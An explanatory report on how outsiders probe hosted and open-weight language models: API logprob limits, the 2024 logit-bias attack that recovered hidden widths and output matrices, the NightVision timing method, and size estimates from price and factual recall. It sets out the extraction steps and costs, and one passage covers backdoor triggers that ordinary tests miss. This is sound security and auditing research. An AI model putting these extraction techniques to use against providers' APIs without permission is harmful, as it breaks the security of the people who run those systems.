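# How outsiders study AI models through APIs and downloaded weights

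## What an API returns and what a downloaded model contains

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing. Training sets the values of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model responds to a prompt. Most people with a reason to study a model, such as academics, regulators, business customers and safety evaluators, had no part in building it. They can study it in two ways, depending on how the developer has released it.

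A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and outsiders can only send it text and read what comes back. Programs do this through an API (application programming interface), and each address at which a provider serves a named model is an endpoint. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model, run it and inspect its internals. The most capable models are mostly hosted. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 hosted models held the top four places on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and open-weight models held the next four.

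### One request, step by step

Suppose a user sends the words "The capital of Australia is". A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Each number selects one row of a large table, and that row is a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden dimension. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the rest of the computation in terms of the residual stream: every token position carries a running vector, and the model's layers update it one after another. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both add their result to the stream, an update that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses,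 in slightly different symbols, as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ the contribution of attention and fₗ that of the feed-forward part. For a sense of scale, Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, so the prediction of the next token comes from the vector there.

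After the final layer the model rescales that vector and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of logits, one raw score per token. In Gaperon, then, 4,096 numbers fix the scores of the entire vocabulary, and this bottleneck is what lets outsiders recover a hosted model's hidden dimension from its outputs. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

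pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less predictable. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the formula would give these values:

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Logprob | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
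| Canberra | 2 | 66.5% | −0.41 | 86.7% | 50.6% |
| Sydney | 1 | 24.5% | −1.41 | 11.7% | 30.7% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 9.0% | −2.41 | 1.6% | 18.6% |

The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at T = 1. Neighbouring logprobs in the table differ by exactly 1, as the logits do, so anyone who has the logprobs can work out the logits, except for a constant added to all of them.

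### Four levels of access

A user who receives only text sees "Canberra" in this example and doesn't learn the probability of "Sydney". The user could estimate it by sending the prompt a hundred times, and "Sydney" would appear about 24 times, give or take four. Counting is impractical for a token with a probability of one in a million. This text-only access is called black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most third-party evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that it limits how confident an evaluator can be in the results, and that deeper access would reveal dangerous capabilities that testing now misses.

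Some APIs return logprobs along with the text, which gives Sydney's 24.5% in a single request. Authors often file this under "grey-box" access, though the label is loose: Charnock and colleagues also use it for access to some of the model's internal activity. An API returns only the highest few logprobs at each position, and how many depends on the vendor. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tracked the limits across recent releases:

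| Hosted model | Release | Most logprobs per position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | none |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | none |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5, in some configurations |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | none |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5, in some configurations |
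| All Claude models | | none |

The trend has continued. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a caller can request logprobs or set a temperature only with the model's reasoning switched off. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so these two presumably return no logprobs. Cutting the number of most probable tokens listed from 20 to 5 also makes models harder to compare. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares two models by their most probable next tokens, points out that two lists of five may have few or no tokens in common.

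Logprobs are easier to get outside the largest companies. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned between 5 and 20 logprobs. However, the values are noisy. When they repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the logprobs fluctuated around their averages because other users' requests in the same batch and differences between machines slightly alter the arithmetic.

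Downloading the weights gives an outsider white-box access, which removes these limits. The outsider can read every logit and the residual stream at every layer, compute how strongly each internal value affects an output, and rerun the model with changed weights. *System1-Arena* (2026) makes modest use of this access. The benchmark gives open-weight models multiple-choice questions, such as which date falls 80 days after 18 March 1968, and measures the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the point where the answer starts. More ambitious uses are harder because nothing labels what the internal values represent. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) mostly sets internal information aside, arguing that it is hard to use in such complicated networks.

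An outsider who also has the weights of an earlier version of a model can see what changed. Developers usually build models in stages. In each stage, further training on new examples turns a base model into a fine-tune. AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026) counted over 1,700 public fine-tunes of one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tune's gives the weight difference, ΔW, which isolates the effect of the later training from what the model had already learned.

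Sometimes developers release the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model as a LoRA adapter. The adapter is a pair of thin matrices, B and A, and the software adds their product BA to one of the base model's weight matrices, so that ΔW = BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. An adapter of rank 8 (the rank is the width of the thin matrices) needs only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers to change it, or 0.4% as many. In other cases, outsiders can't calculate the difference because they have no base model to subtract. In August 2026, the European Open Source AI Index, a public database of releases, listed the base model of both OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as "unspecified".

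### The product around a hosted model

So far this has treated a hosted model as if the API led straight to the weights. Usually several other components stand in between.

The system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's message. Its instructions outrank the user's, as OpenAI's *Create a model response* documents for its API. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and updates to it do not apply to the API, so the same model can behave differently in the apps and through the API. Anthropic publishes a core version of this prompt. In September 2026 the blogger Simon Willison asked Claude about a passage that was missing from the published version, and the reply described further blocks covering memory, search and other tools. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent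 with Anthropic's description of the published text as one version, used in some chats. System prompts can also change without warning. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Filters are another component. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes these classifiers as smaller automated AI systems. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the apps send many blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and blocked requests about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8, with a notice naming the model that answered. API customers have to turn on this fallback themselves. The classifiers also check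 web results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

Some products choose between models on ordinary requests too. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* described a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picked one of them for each message. Smaller versions handled messages after a user reached a usage limit.

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and some APIs charge for this reasoning without returning it. OpenAI's API reports and bills for the number of reasoning tokens but withholds the tokens themselves, offering at most a summary. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar policy, in which no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning and a different model writes the summary.

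A provider can change all of this while keeping the model's name the same. *LLMbench* (2026) notes that providers routinely update weights, filters and routing without publishing full changelogs, and treats each recorded answer as a snapshot.

An API test is therefore a test of the whole system. If a hosted model refuses a question, the cause may be its weights, the system prompt or a classifier, and the text of the refusal often doesn't show which. This is the right kind of test for a regulator who wants to know what the public encounters, but it is a poor guide to what the weights would do in a different system. Tests on downloaded weights can miss how a product built on them will behave, since the company that builds it will add its own system prompt and filters.

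### What a downloaded release holds and what it lacks

A typical open-weight release is a folder that includes a configuration file. This file lists the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers, the hidden dimension and the vocabulary size, so anyone can look up what they would have to infer for a hosted model. It also shows whether the model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small gating network selects a few of them for each token. The size of such a model can mean either its total number of parameters or the number it uses for each token. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E has 128 experts and uses 17 billion parameters per token, but its full set of weights is many times larger.

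The tokenizer files hold the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into tokens, and they can also contain evidence of which earlier model it was built from. The chat template is a short script that joins the system prompt and the messages into one sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each turn begins. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the format for its open-weight gpt-oss puts the reasoning and the final answer in separate channels. Anyone who runs the model can therefore read its raw reasoning, which OpenAI withholds for its hosted models. By far the largest files contain the weight tensors, named arrays of numbers, with one or more for each part of each layer.

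A downloaded model usually comes without its training data or the recipe, which covers how the developer gathered and filtered the data, the order in which the model was trained on it, and the later training that shaped its tone and refusals. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. This count covers only prominent models, and Mozilla mentions an exception, a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code. AI World names another, the Olmo models of the nonprofit Ai2, which come with their training corpus, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs.

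The gap matters most for deliberately hidden behaviour. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger, such as containing a certain word or phrase. The trigger in the Gaperon study, for example, makes the model change language. Ordinary tests will miss a backdoor unless one of their prompts happens to contain the trigger, and without the training data nobody can look for the examples that put it there. Chauvin and colleagues warn that an insider, a bad update or a compromised supplier could introduce a backdoor into a hosted model too. Researchers have developed ways to search weights for triggers, with mixed success.

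### Studying a model and copying it

Learning a fact about a hosted model, such as that its hidden dimension is 4,096, doesn't give an outsider the model's abilities or let them do anything new with it. To copy those abilities, a rival uses distillation, which means collecting a large number of the model's answers and training another model on them. This requires no knowledge of the original's architecture.

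Research and distillation can look alike to the company, since both may involve many unusual queries and an interest in the model's reasoning. Anthropic has a classifier for distillation on its Fable models and bills customers for requests that the classifier stops before any output. Attempts to extract the models' reasoning also get no fallback answer. A researcher who doesn't want to copy anything may well run into the same barriers.

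Outsiders try to learn four things about a model: what it is (its size, its ancestry, and whether an endpoint serves the advertised model), what text it was trained on, what instructions its operator has given it, and what it might do that nobody has yet seen. Weights help a great deal with size and ancestry. They don't contain a hosted product's system prompt, so an outsider has to extract it through the API. Unseen behaviour is hard to find at every level of access, because a tester observes only what the chosen prompts bring out, and the downloaded files don't list the inputs that trigger it.

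## Inferring width, depth and size from probabilities and response times

Companies rarely publish the width (or hidden dimension), depth (the number of layers) or parameter count of their hosted models. This makes comparisons hard to interpret, because one model may beat another through better training or simply by being several times larger. Since 2024, researchers have found ways to estimate these numbers from outside. The probabilities that an API returns can reveal the width, and response times give a rougher idea of the depth.

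### Why the outputs reveal the width

In symbols, a model's last step multiplies its final vector h, which has length d, by the output matrix W to give the logits z:

z = Wh

The logit vector z has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, but it depends on only d numbers. It is always a weighted sum of the d columns of W, with the entries of h as the weights, and this restriction is called the softmax bottleneck.

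Take a toy model with five tokens and d = 2, and give it three prompts:

| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt A, h = (1, 0) | Logit for prompt B, h = (0, 1) | Logit for prompt C, h = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Sydney | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Melbourne | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Perth | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Hobart | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 0 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can still notice that column C equals twice column A plus column B. Any further prompt would also give a combination of A and B. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2. In general, n prompts give a logit matrix Z = WH, where the columns of H are the n final vectors. H has only d rows, so the rank of Z is at most d. With enough varied prompts the rank normally reaches d, so an outsider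 can find the width by adding prompts until the rank stops rising.

Real measurements contain rounding errors, which make every column slightly independent of the rest. Researchers therefore look at singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple rank-one patterns, and the singular values measure how strong those patterns are. The number of non-zero singular values equals the rank. In the toy case, the singular values are 5.72, 2.87 and 0. If the API reported Canberra's logit of 4 as 4.01, the third would become about 0.0025, still more than a thousand times smaller than the second. The width is the number of singular values before this sudden drop.

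Logprobs differ from logits by a constant that varies from prompt to prompt, which can raise the rank by one. Subtracting each column's average removes the constant.

### Recovering hidden logits with a bias

In 2023 no major API returned the full list of logits. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that a caller could work out the logit of any token by combining two settings in OpenAI's and Google's APIs. One setting returned the logprobs of the few most probable tokens. The other, called logit bias, adds a number of the caller's choice to a token's logit before the softmax. Programmers use it to ban or force a word.

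The principle works even if the API shows only the logprob of the most probable token. Write S for the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the vocabulary, so that the top token's logprob is

y = z_top − log S

Now apply a bias of −1 to some other token t, which has the unknown probability p. Its term in the sum was pS and becomes pS/e, so the whole sum becomes S(1 − p + p/e). The top token's logprob rises to

y′ = z_top − log S − log(1 − p + p/e)

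Subtracting one equation from the other removes z_top and S, and solving for p gives

p = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

In the earlier example with three cities, Canberra had a probability of 66.5% and Sydney 24.5%. A bias of −1 on Sydney raises Canberra to 78.7%. The formula gives Sydney's original probability as (1 − 0.665/0.787) / 0.632, or 24.5%, even though the API returned nothing about Sydney.

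For their main experiments Carlini and colleagues used a faster variant, suited to an API that returned five logprobs. A large bias B pushes four chosen tokens into the top five, next to the usual top token R. All five logprobs contain the same log-sum, so it cancels, and the difference between the logits of t and R is

z_t − z_R = y_t − y_R − B

So each request yields four logits. Repeating this for many tokens and prompts fills the logit matrix, whose singular values reveal the width d. This requires logits for only somewhat more than d tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

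The researchers first checked the method on open-weight models. It gave widths of 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 65B, both correct to within two, and 2,047 for a Pythia model whose true width is 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the 768 listed in the configuration because the model uses only 757 dimensions. The method therefore measures the width a model uses, which can differ slightly from the width its developer chose.

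### What the 2024 attacks found

With OpenAI's permission, the team then ran the attack on five hosted models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

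OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the last two. The evidence is unusually strong for this field, because outsiders can seldom check an estimate against the true value.

For ada and babbage, the team also recovered the output matrix W itself, but only "up to symmetries", because different matrices can produce the same outputs. If G is any invertible d × d matrix, a model with the output matrix WG and the final vectors G⁻¹h has the same logits, since (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh. In the toy model, swapping the two columns of W and the two entries of every h would leave the outputs unchanged. After the team chose the G that best aligned their matrix with the real one, the typical error was below 0.001. The attack recovers only this last layer, because the earlier layers contain non-linear steps and the rank argument fails there.

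Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers like powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would raise the apparent rank. That may well be right, but the measured value was about 12% higher, and OpenAI never released the true width.

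They also guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters per token, because most known models of that width did. They added that the total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model.

Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a security flaw and proposed defences. Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might prefer to leave it unfixed, because knowing the width does little to help a competitor, and full outputs let customers check for unannounced changes to a model.

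### How providers closed the gap

Providers sided with the first view. Carlini's team notified the affected companies in December 2023, according to its blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google changed its API after a 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that combine logprobs with logit bias. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack never worked on its models.

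The restriction made the attack more expensive but still possible. An attacker with only logit bias can raise a token's bias until the model starts to output it, and the bias at that point reveals the logit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that access to both settings made the attack ten times cheaper. Removing logit bias completely would have been safer, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it.

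OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists logit bias, up to 20 logprobs per position and temperatures between 0 and 2, but warns that support differs by model. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a logit bias but refused logprobs, which is consistent with the defence of offering one but not both. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user's survey found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one logprob per position and gave a server error when asked for two or more. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 returned 20, so some of what the survey found may have been a fault. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that logprobs are unavailable for GPT-6 Astra.

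The 2024 attacks therefore no longer work against the largest providers. Until July 2026, it was unclear whether a single logprob per token was still enough to find a model's width.

### NightVision: finding the width from one logprob at a time

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called NightVision in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. It uses the response time and the logprob of the token the model produced, and doesn't need logit bias.

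Without a bias, an outsider learns a token's logprob only when the model happens to produce that token. Repeated queries for the capital of Australia will return the same few tokens, leaving nearly all of the logit matrix empty. The rank can be calculated only from a matrix without gaps, so the same tokens have to appear for every prompt. Ellis and colleagues call these tokens the common set, which must contain more than d tokens.

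They did this with prompts that give the model little basis for predicting the next token. Each prompt consists of five random characters from groups such as Arabic, Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols. An automated search keeps the prompts that spread the model's predictions most evenly across tokens, and a temperature of 2 spreads them further. In one example, the 100 most probable tokens had a combined probability of 68% at the normal temperature and 14% at a temperature of 2. For a more predictable prompt, the figures were 95% and 34%.

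NightVision sends each of 20,000 such prompts up to a million times and records every token with its logprob. It then repeatedly drops the prompt or token with the most gaps until no gaps are left. The method needs many requests because rare tokens take a long time to appear. If all V tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely, the number of requests for D prompts would grow roughly as V × D × ln D. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 20,000 prompts, that comes to about 20 billion requests, which is also the most the team used.

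The last step is to find d from the completed matrix. Ellis and colleagues use eigenvalues, which here are the squares of the singular values. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed nearly every entry of the logit matrix and saw a sharp drop at d. NightVision has only the sampled logprobs of the common set, and its eigenvalues shrink gradually into the rounding noise. It therefore takes the point where the curve bends most, within a range set by two other features of the slope, and rounds up to a multiple of 128. For OLMo-3 7B, the range was 3,585 to 4,730, and the estimate was very close to the true 4,096.

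For Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same width, the estimated range was 1,655 to 3,077, entirely below the true width. Even a million samples per prompt were too few to reveal the full rank. This kind of error makes a model look narrower than it is, whereas the corrupted outputs that Finlayson and colleagues suspected would make it look wider.

Across 32 open-weight models, the estimated width was off by an average of 23%. It was within 10% for twelve models, including four for which it was exact. The average error was lowest for mixture-of-experts models, at 9%. The largest errors, from 49% to 64%, were for several ordinary models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families. None of the models was wider than 4,096 or had more than about 30 billion parameters. A leading hosted model is probably wider, so estimating its width would require a larger common set and still more requests.

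Ellis and colleagues say that models with billions of parameters take more than 200 billion tokens. That is 5 billion requests of about 40 tokens each, including one output token. At OpenAI's list price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the requests would cost about $440,000 for GPT-6 Sol. They would cost about $22,000 for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.2 Astra is priced at $8 and $40, as Willison noted in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (2026), so the total would be $1.76 million if the model returned logprobs. An outsider sending a thousand requests a second would need 58 days, and a provider would surely notice billions of five-character prompts in Braille and emoji.

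The 2024 attack found the exact width of babbage for $2. By the team's own comparison, NightVision uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as an attack with logit bias, even though its estimate only has to be within 30% of the right answer. The restrictions have made the width expensive to find and the result much less precise, but outsiders can still estimate it.

### Depth and parameter count from response times

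The second half of NightVision is far cheaper, at about 10 million tokens. Before a model can produce its first token, it has to process the whole prompt. Attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, so for long prompts the work in each layer grows with the square of the prompt's length. Ellis and colleagues model the time to the first token as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt in tokens and d the width. The constants α and β depend on the hardware and software, and the team estimates them from models whose dimensions are public. They then send the target model prompts of various lengths, ask for a single token of output each time and measure how quickly T rises with ℓ². Dividing this slope by β and by the estimated width gives the depth. If the slope is twice that of a 32-layer model with the same width and on the same hardware, the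 target should have 64 layers.

The parameter count follows from a formula for the design that Meta's Llama models use. With the team's default proportions for the parts of each layer, and leaving out a negligible term, it is

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

For Llama-3.1-8B, with V = 128,256, d = 4,096 and L = 32, this gives 8.03 billion parameters, which is correct. However, an error in the width also makes the depth and total wrong, because timing determines only the product of L and d. If the estimated width were 3,072, the estimated depth would be 43 layers and the total 6.0 billion.

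When the true width was known, estimates of both depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. An error of that size would put the estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model at either 3.8 or 12.2 billion. For smaller models the error was often above 100%, because overheads unrelated to the model's dimensions took up too much of the response time. When each step used the previous step's estimates, the average errors for a group of larger models were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count.

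Even these figures probably overstate how well the method would work on a commercial service. The researchers ran the models on their own GPUs, one request at a time, and assumed they knew the exact vocabulary size. Where possible, they also looked up the proportions of each model's layers, which an outsider wouldn't know for a hosted model. A commercial service adds network delays, queues and other users' requests. Switching between two types of GPU made the estimates only slightly worse after recalibration, but the researchers recalibrated using other models whose response times they could measure on the new hardware. The Qwen3.5 models needed a separate calibration because some of their layers use a form of attention that needs less computation.

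Mixture-of-experts models cause a more basic difficulty, since most of their parameters sit idle for any given token. The model list that Ellis and colleagues provide shows how little the dimensions can reveal about total size:

| Model | Width | Layers | Total parameters | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 16 | 1.24 billion | ordinary |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2,048 | 16 | 6.92 billion | mixture-of-experts |
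| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 36 | 3.09 billion | ordinary |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 48 | 30.5 billion | mixture-of-experts |

All four have the same width. The first two also have the same depth, but one is more than five times as large as the other. With the default proportions and the correct dimensions, the formula gives 3.2 billion parameters for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is close to the 3.4 billion the model uses per token but about a tenth of its total.

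### Estimates from speed and price

Generation speed and price are simpler clues to a model's size, and neither requires special access. To generate each token, the hardware has to read all the parameters that the model uses for it. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, stored at one byte each, the hardware reads 100 gigabytes per token. Chips that can together read 10 terabytes a second can therefore produce at most 100 tokens a second for one user. An analyst can run this calculation backwards to estimate size from a measured speed, but has to guess the number of chips, their memory speed and the precision of the weights. To estimate size from price, an analyst plots price against size for open-weight models, fits a curve and reads off the size that corresponds to a hosted model's price. This assumes that prices follow costs and that costs follow size.

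The Decoder reported that the research group Epoch AI had used speed and price to estimate that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The original GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion. Epoch AI's estimates are for models from 2024 and are best read as orders of magnitude.

OpenAI's announcements show how easily such figures can go wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights. An estimate that treats size as inversely proportional to speed would have fallen by almost 30%. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and in August it announced a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than the standard mode.

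Prices also reflect competition and company policy. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cost the same per token, as did their predecessors, but the two models are very unlikely to be the same size. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doubles the price of cached input for its GPT-5.6 models on very long prompts, while Anthropic charges a constant rate.

For mixture-of-experts models, speed and price mostly reflect the number of parameters in use. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, forecasts that the largest models will grow from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to perhaps 240 trillion in 2028. It considers a price of $14 per million input tokens for the 2028 model, compared with $10 for GPT-6 Astra. If this is roughly right, price will be almost useless for estimating total size. Counting the obscure facts a model can reproduce is a more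 direct way to estimate the total, because its parameters have to store them.

### What the dimensions say about behaviour

An outsider learns very little about a model's behaviour from its width and depth. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, but different organisations trained them on different data. Fine-tuning normally leaves both numbers unchanged, so a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests has the same dimensions as the base model that hasn't, and as a copy with a backdoor. The recovered output matrix is hardly more informative, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing it.

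The numbers are more useful for questions about resources, because they help an outsider judge how much computing power a model needs or whether a cheap new model is really a smaller one. A change in width would also be strong evidence that a provider had replaced the model behind an endpoint, although logprobs can reveal much subtler updates. An auditor still has to assume that the provider isn't trying to mislead anyone. Carlini and colleagues showed that a provider could make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, look like a model with a width of 1,024.

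## Estimating size from what a model remembers

The number of facts a mixture-of-experts model can recall depends on all its parameters, unlike its speed and price, because the facts are spread across its experts. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate a hosted model's total size from how much it can recall. This requires only the model's text output, so it works even when an API returns no logprobs.

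### Why memory puts a floor under size

A model that has learned to multiply can work out 17 × 24 without having seen the answer. To say that the town of Eliot in Maine dates from 1810, it must either have the year stored in its parameters or guess it. Better training can make a small model reason like a larger one, but there is a limit to how many unrelated facts any model can store per parameter.

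Information theory measures this in bits. Picking one year out of 500 plausible ones takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Published estimates put a model's storage capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites two of them: about 2 bits from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who used invented facts, and about 3.6 bits from John Morris and colleagues. If a model has stored I bits of facts and its capacity is c bits per parameter, its parameter count N must satisfy

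N ≥ I / c

A model that stored a billion unrelated founding years would hold 9 billion bits, so it would need at least 4.5 billion parameters if each parameter holds 2 bits, or at least 2.5 billion if each holds 3.6 bits.

No test can ask a billion questions, though. Li's has 1,400, and at 9 bits each a model could store all the answers in about 6,300 parameters, so the strict floor on a model's size is far too low to be useful. Li can reach estimates in the trillions only by treating the questions as a sample of everything a model knows and using open-weight models of known size to convert a score into a parameter count.

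### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li, the chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, divided the questions into seven tiers of 200 each. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. A model can only write questions whose answers it knows, so the harder ones come mainly from the Wikidata database and publication records. The questions based on publication records ask for a computer scientist's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

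Six reference models, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine the tiers. A question goes into the tier of the smallest reference model that answers it correctly, and tier 7 holds the questions that defeat all six. Li's results for three other models show how recall fades:

| Tier | Sample question | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 97% | 99% | 100% |
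| 2 | Composer of the Enigma Variations | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 51% | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 26% | 89% | 96% |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 3% | 64% | 95% |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 1% | 23% | 67% |
| 7 | Country of Tadekho Hill | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| | **Overall score** | 39.2% | 68.8% | 82.6% |
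| | **Estimated parameters** | 9 billion | 642 billion | 4.7 trillion |
| | **True parameters** | 8 billion | 671 billion | undisclosed |

Each tier goes from hard to easy over a different range of sizes. Averaging the seven gives something close to a straight line when size is on a logarithmic scale:

A = α log₁₀ N + β

Here A is the overall score and N is the number of parameters in billions. In the revised version of the paper, Li fitted this line to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and found α = 0.159 and β = 0.242. On this fit, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

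To estimate the size of a hosted model, Li turns the equation round:

N = 10^((A − β) / α)

For GPT-5.5, the exponent is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67, so N is about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 either way, from 1.5 to 15 trillion. Because the score is in the exponent, even one more percentage point, or about 14 more correct answers, would raise the estimate by 16%, or 0.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

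Li left out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. These predictions were considerably more accurate than the timing estimates for depth and parameter count.

### How 9.7 trillion became 4.7 trillion

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, scored answers more harshly, deducting a point for a wrong answer and nothing for a refusal. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, which corresponded to 9.7 trillion parameters on the line fitted at the time. That estimate circulated on Twitter.

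In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026) reran Li's code and described two problems. One was that the code replaced every negative tier score with zero, although according to the paper a tier's score could fall below zero. This helped small models most, because they tend to guess when they don't know. Removing the floor lowered the average score from about 5% to −39% for models under 1 billion parameters, but only from 57% to 51% for models above 500 billion. A tenfold increase in size then raised the score by about 28 points instead of 15, so GPT-5.5's lead over the open-weight models implied far fewer extra parameters.

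The other problem was the questions. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 as ambiguous, including 86 about researchers who share a name with another published researcher. In a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the expected answer was Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica have a Cape Simpson too. Some answers in the key were doubtful. Li's key listed Dan Suciu under programming languages, so a model lost a point for naming databases, the field of Suciu's most cited work.

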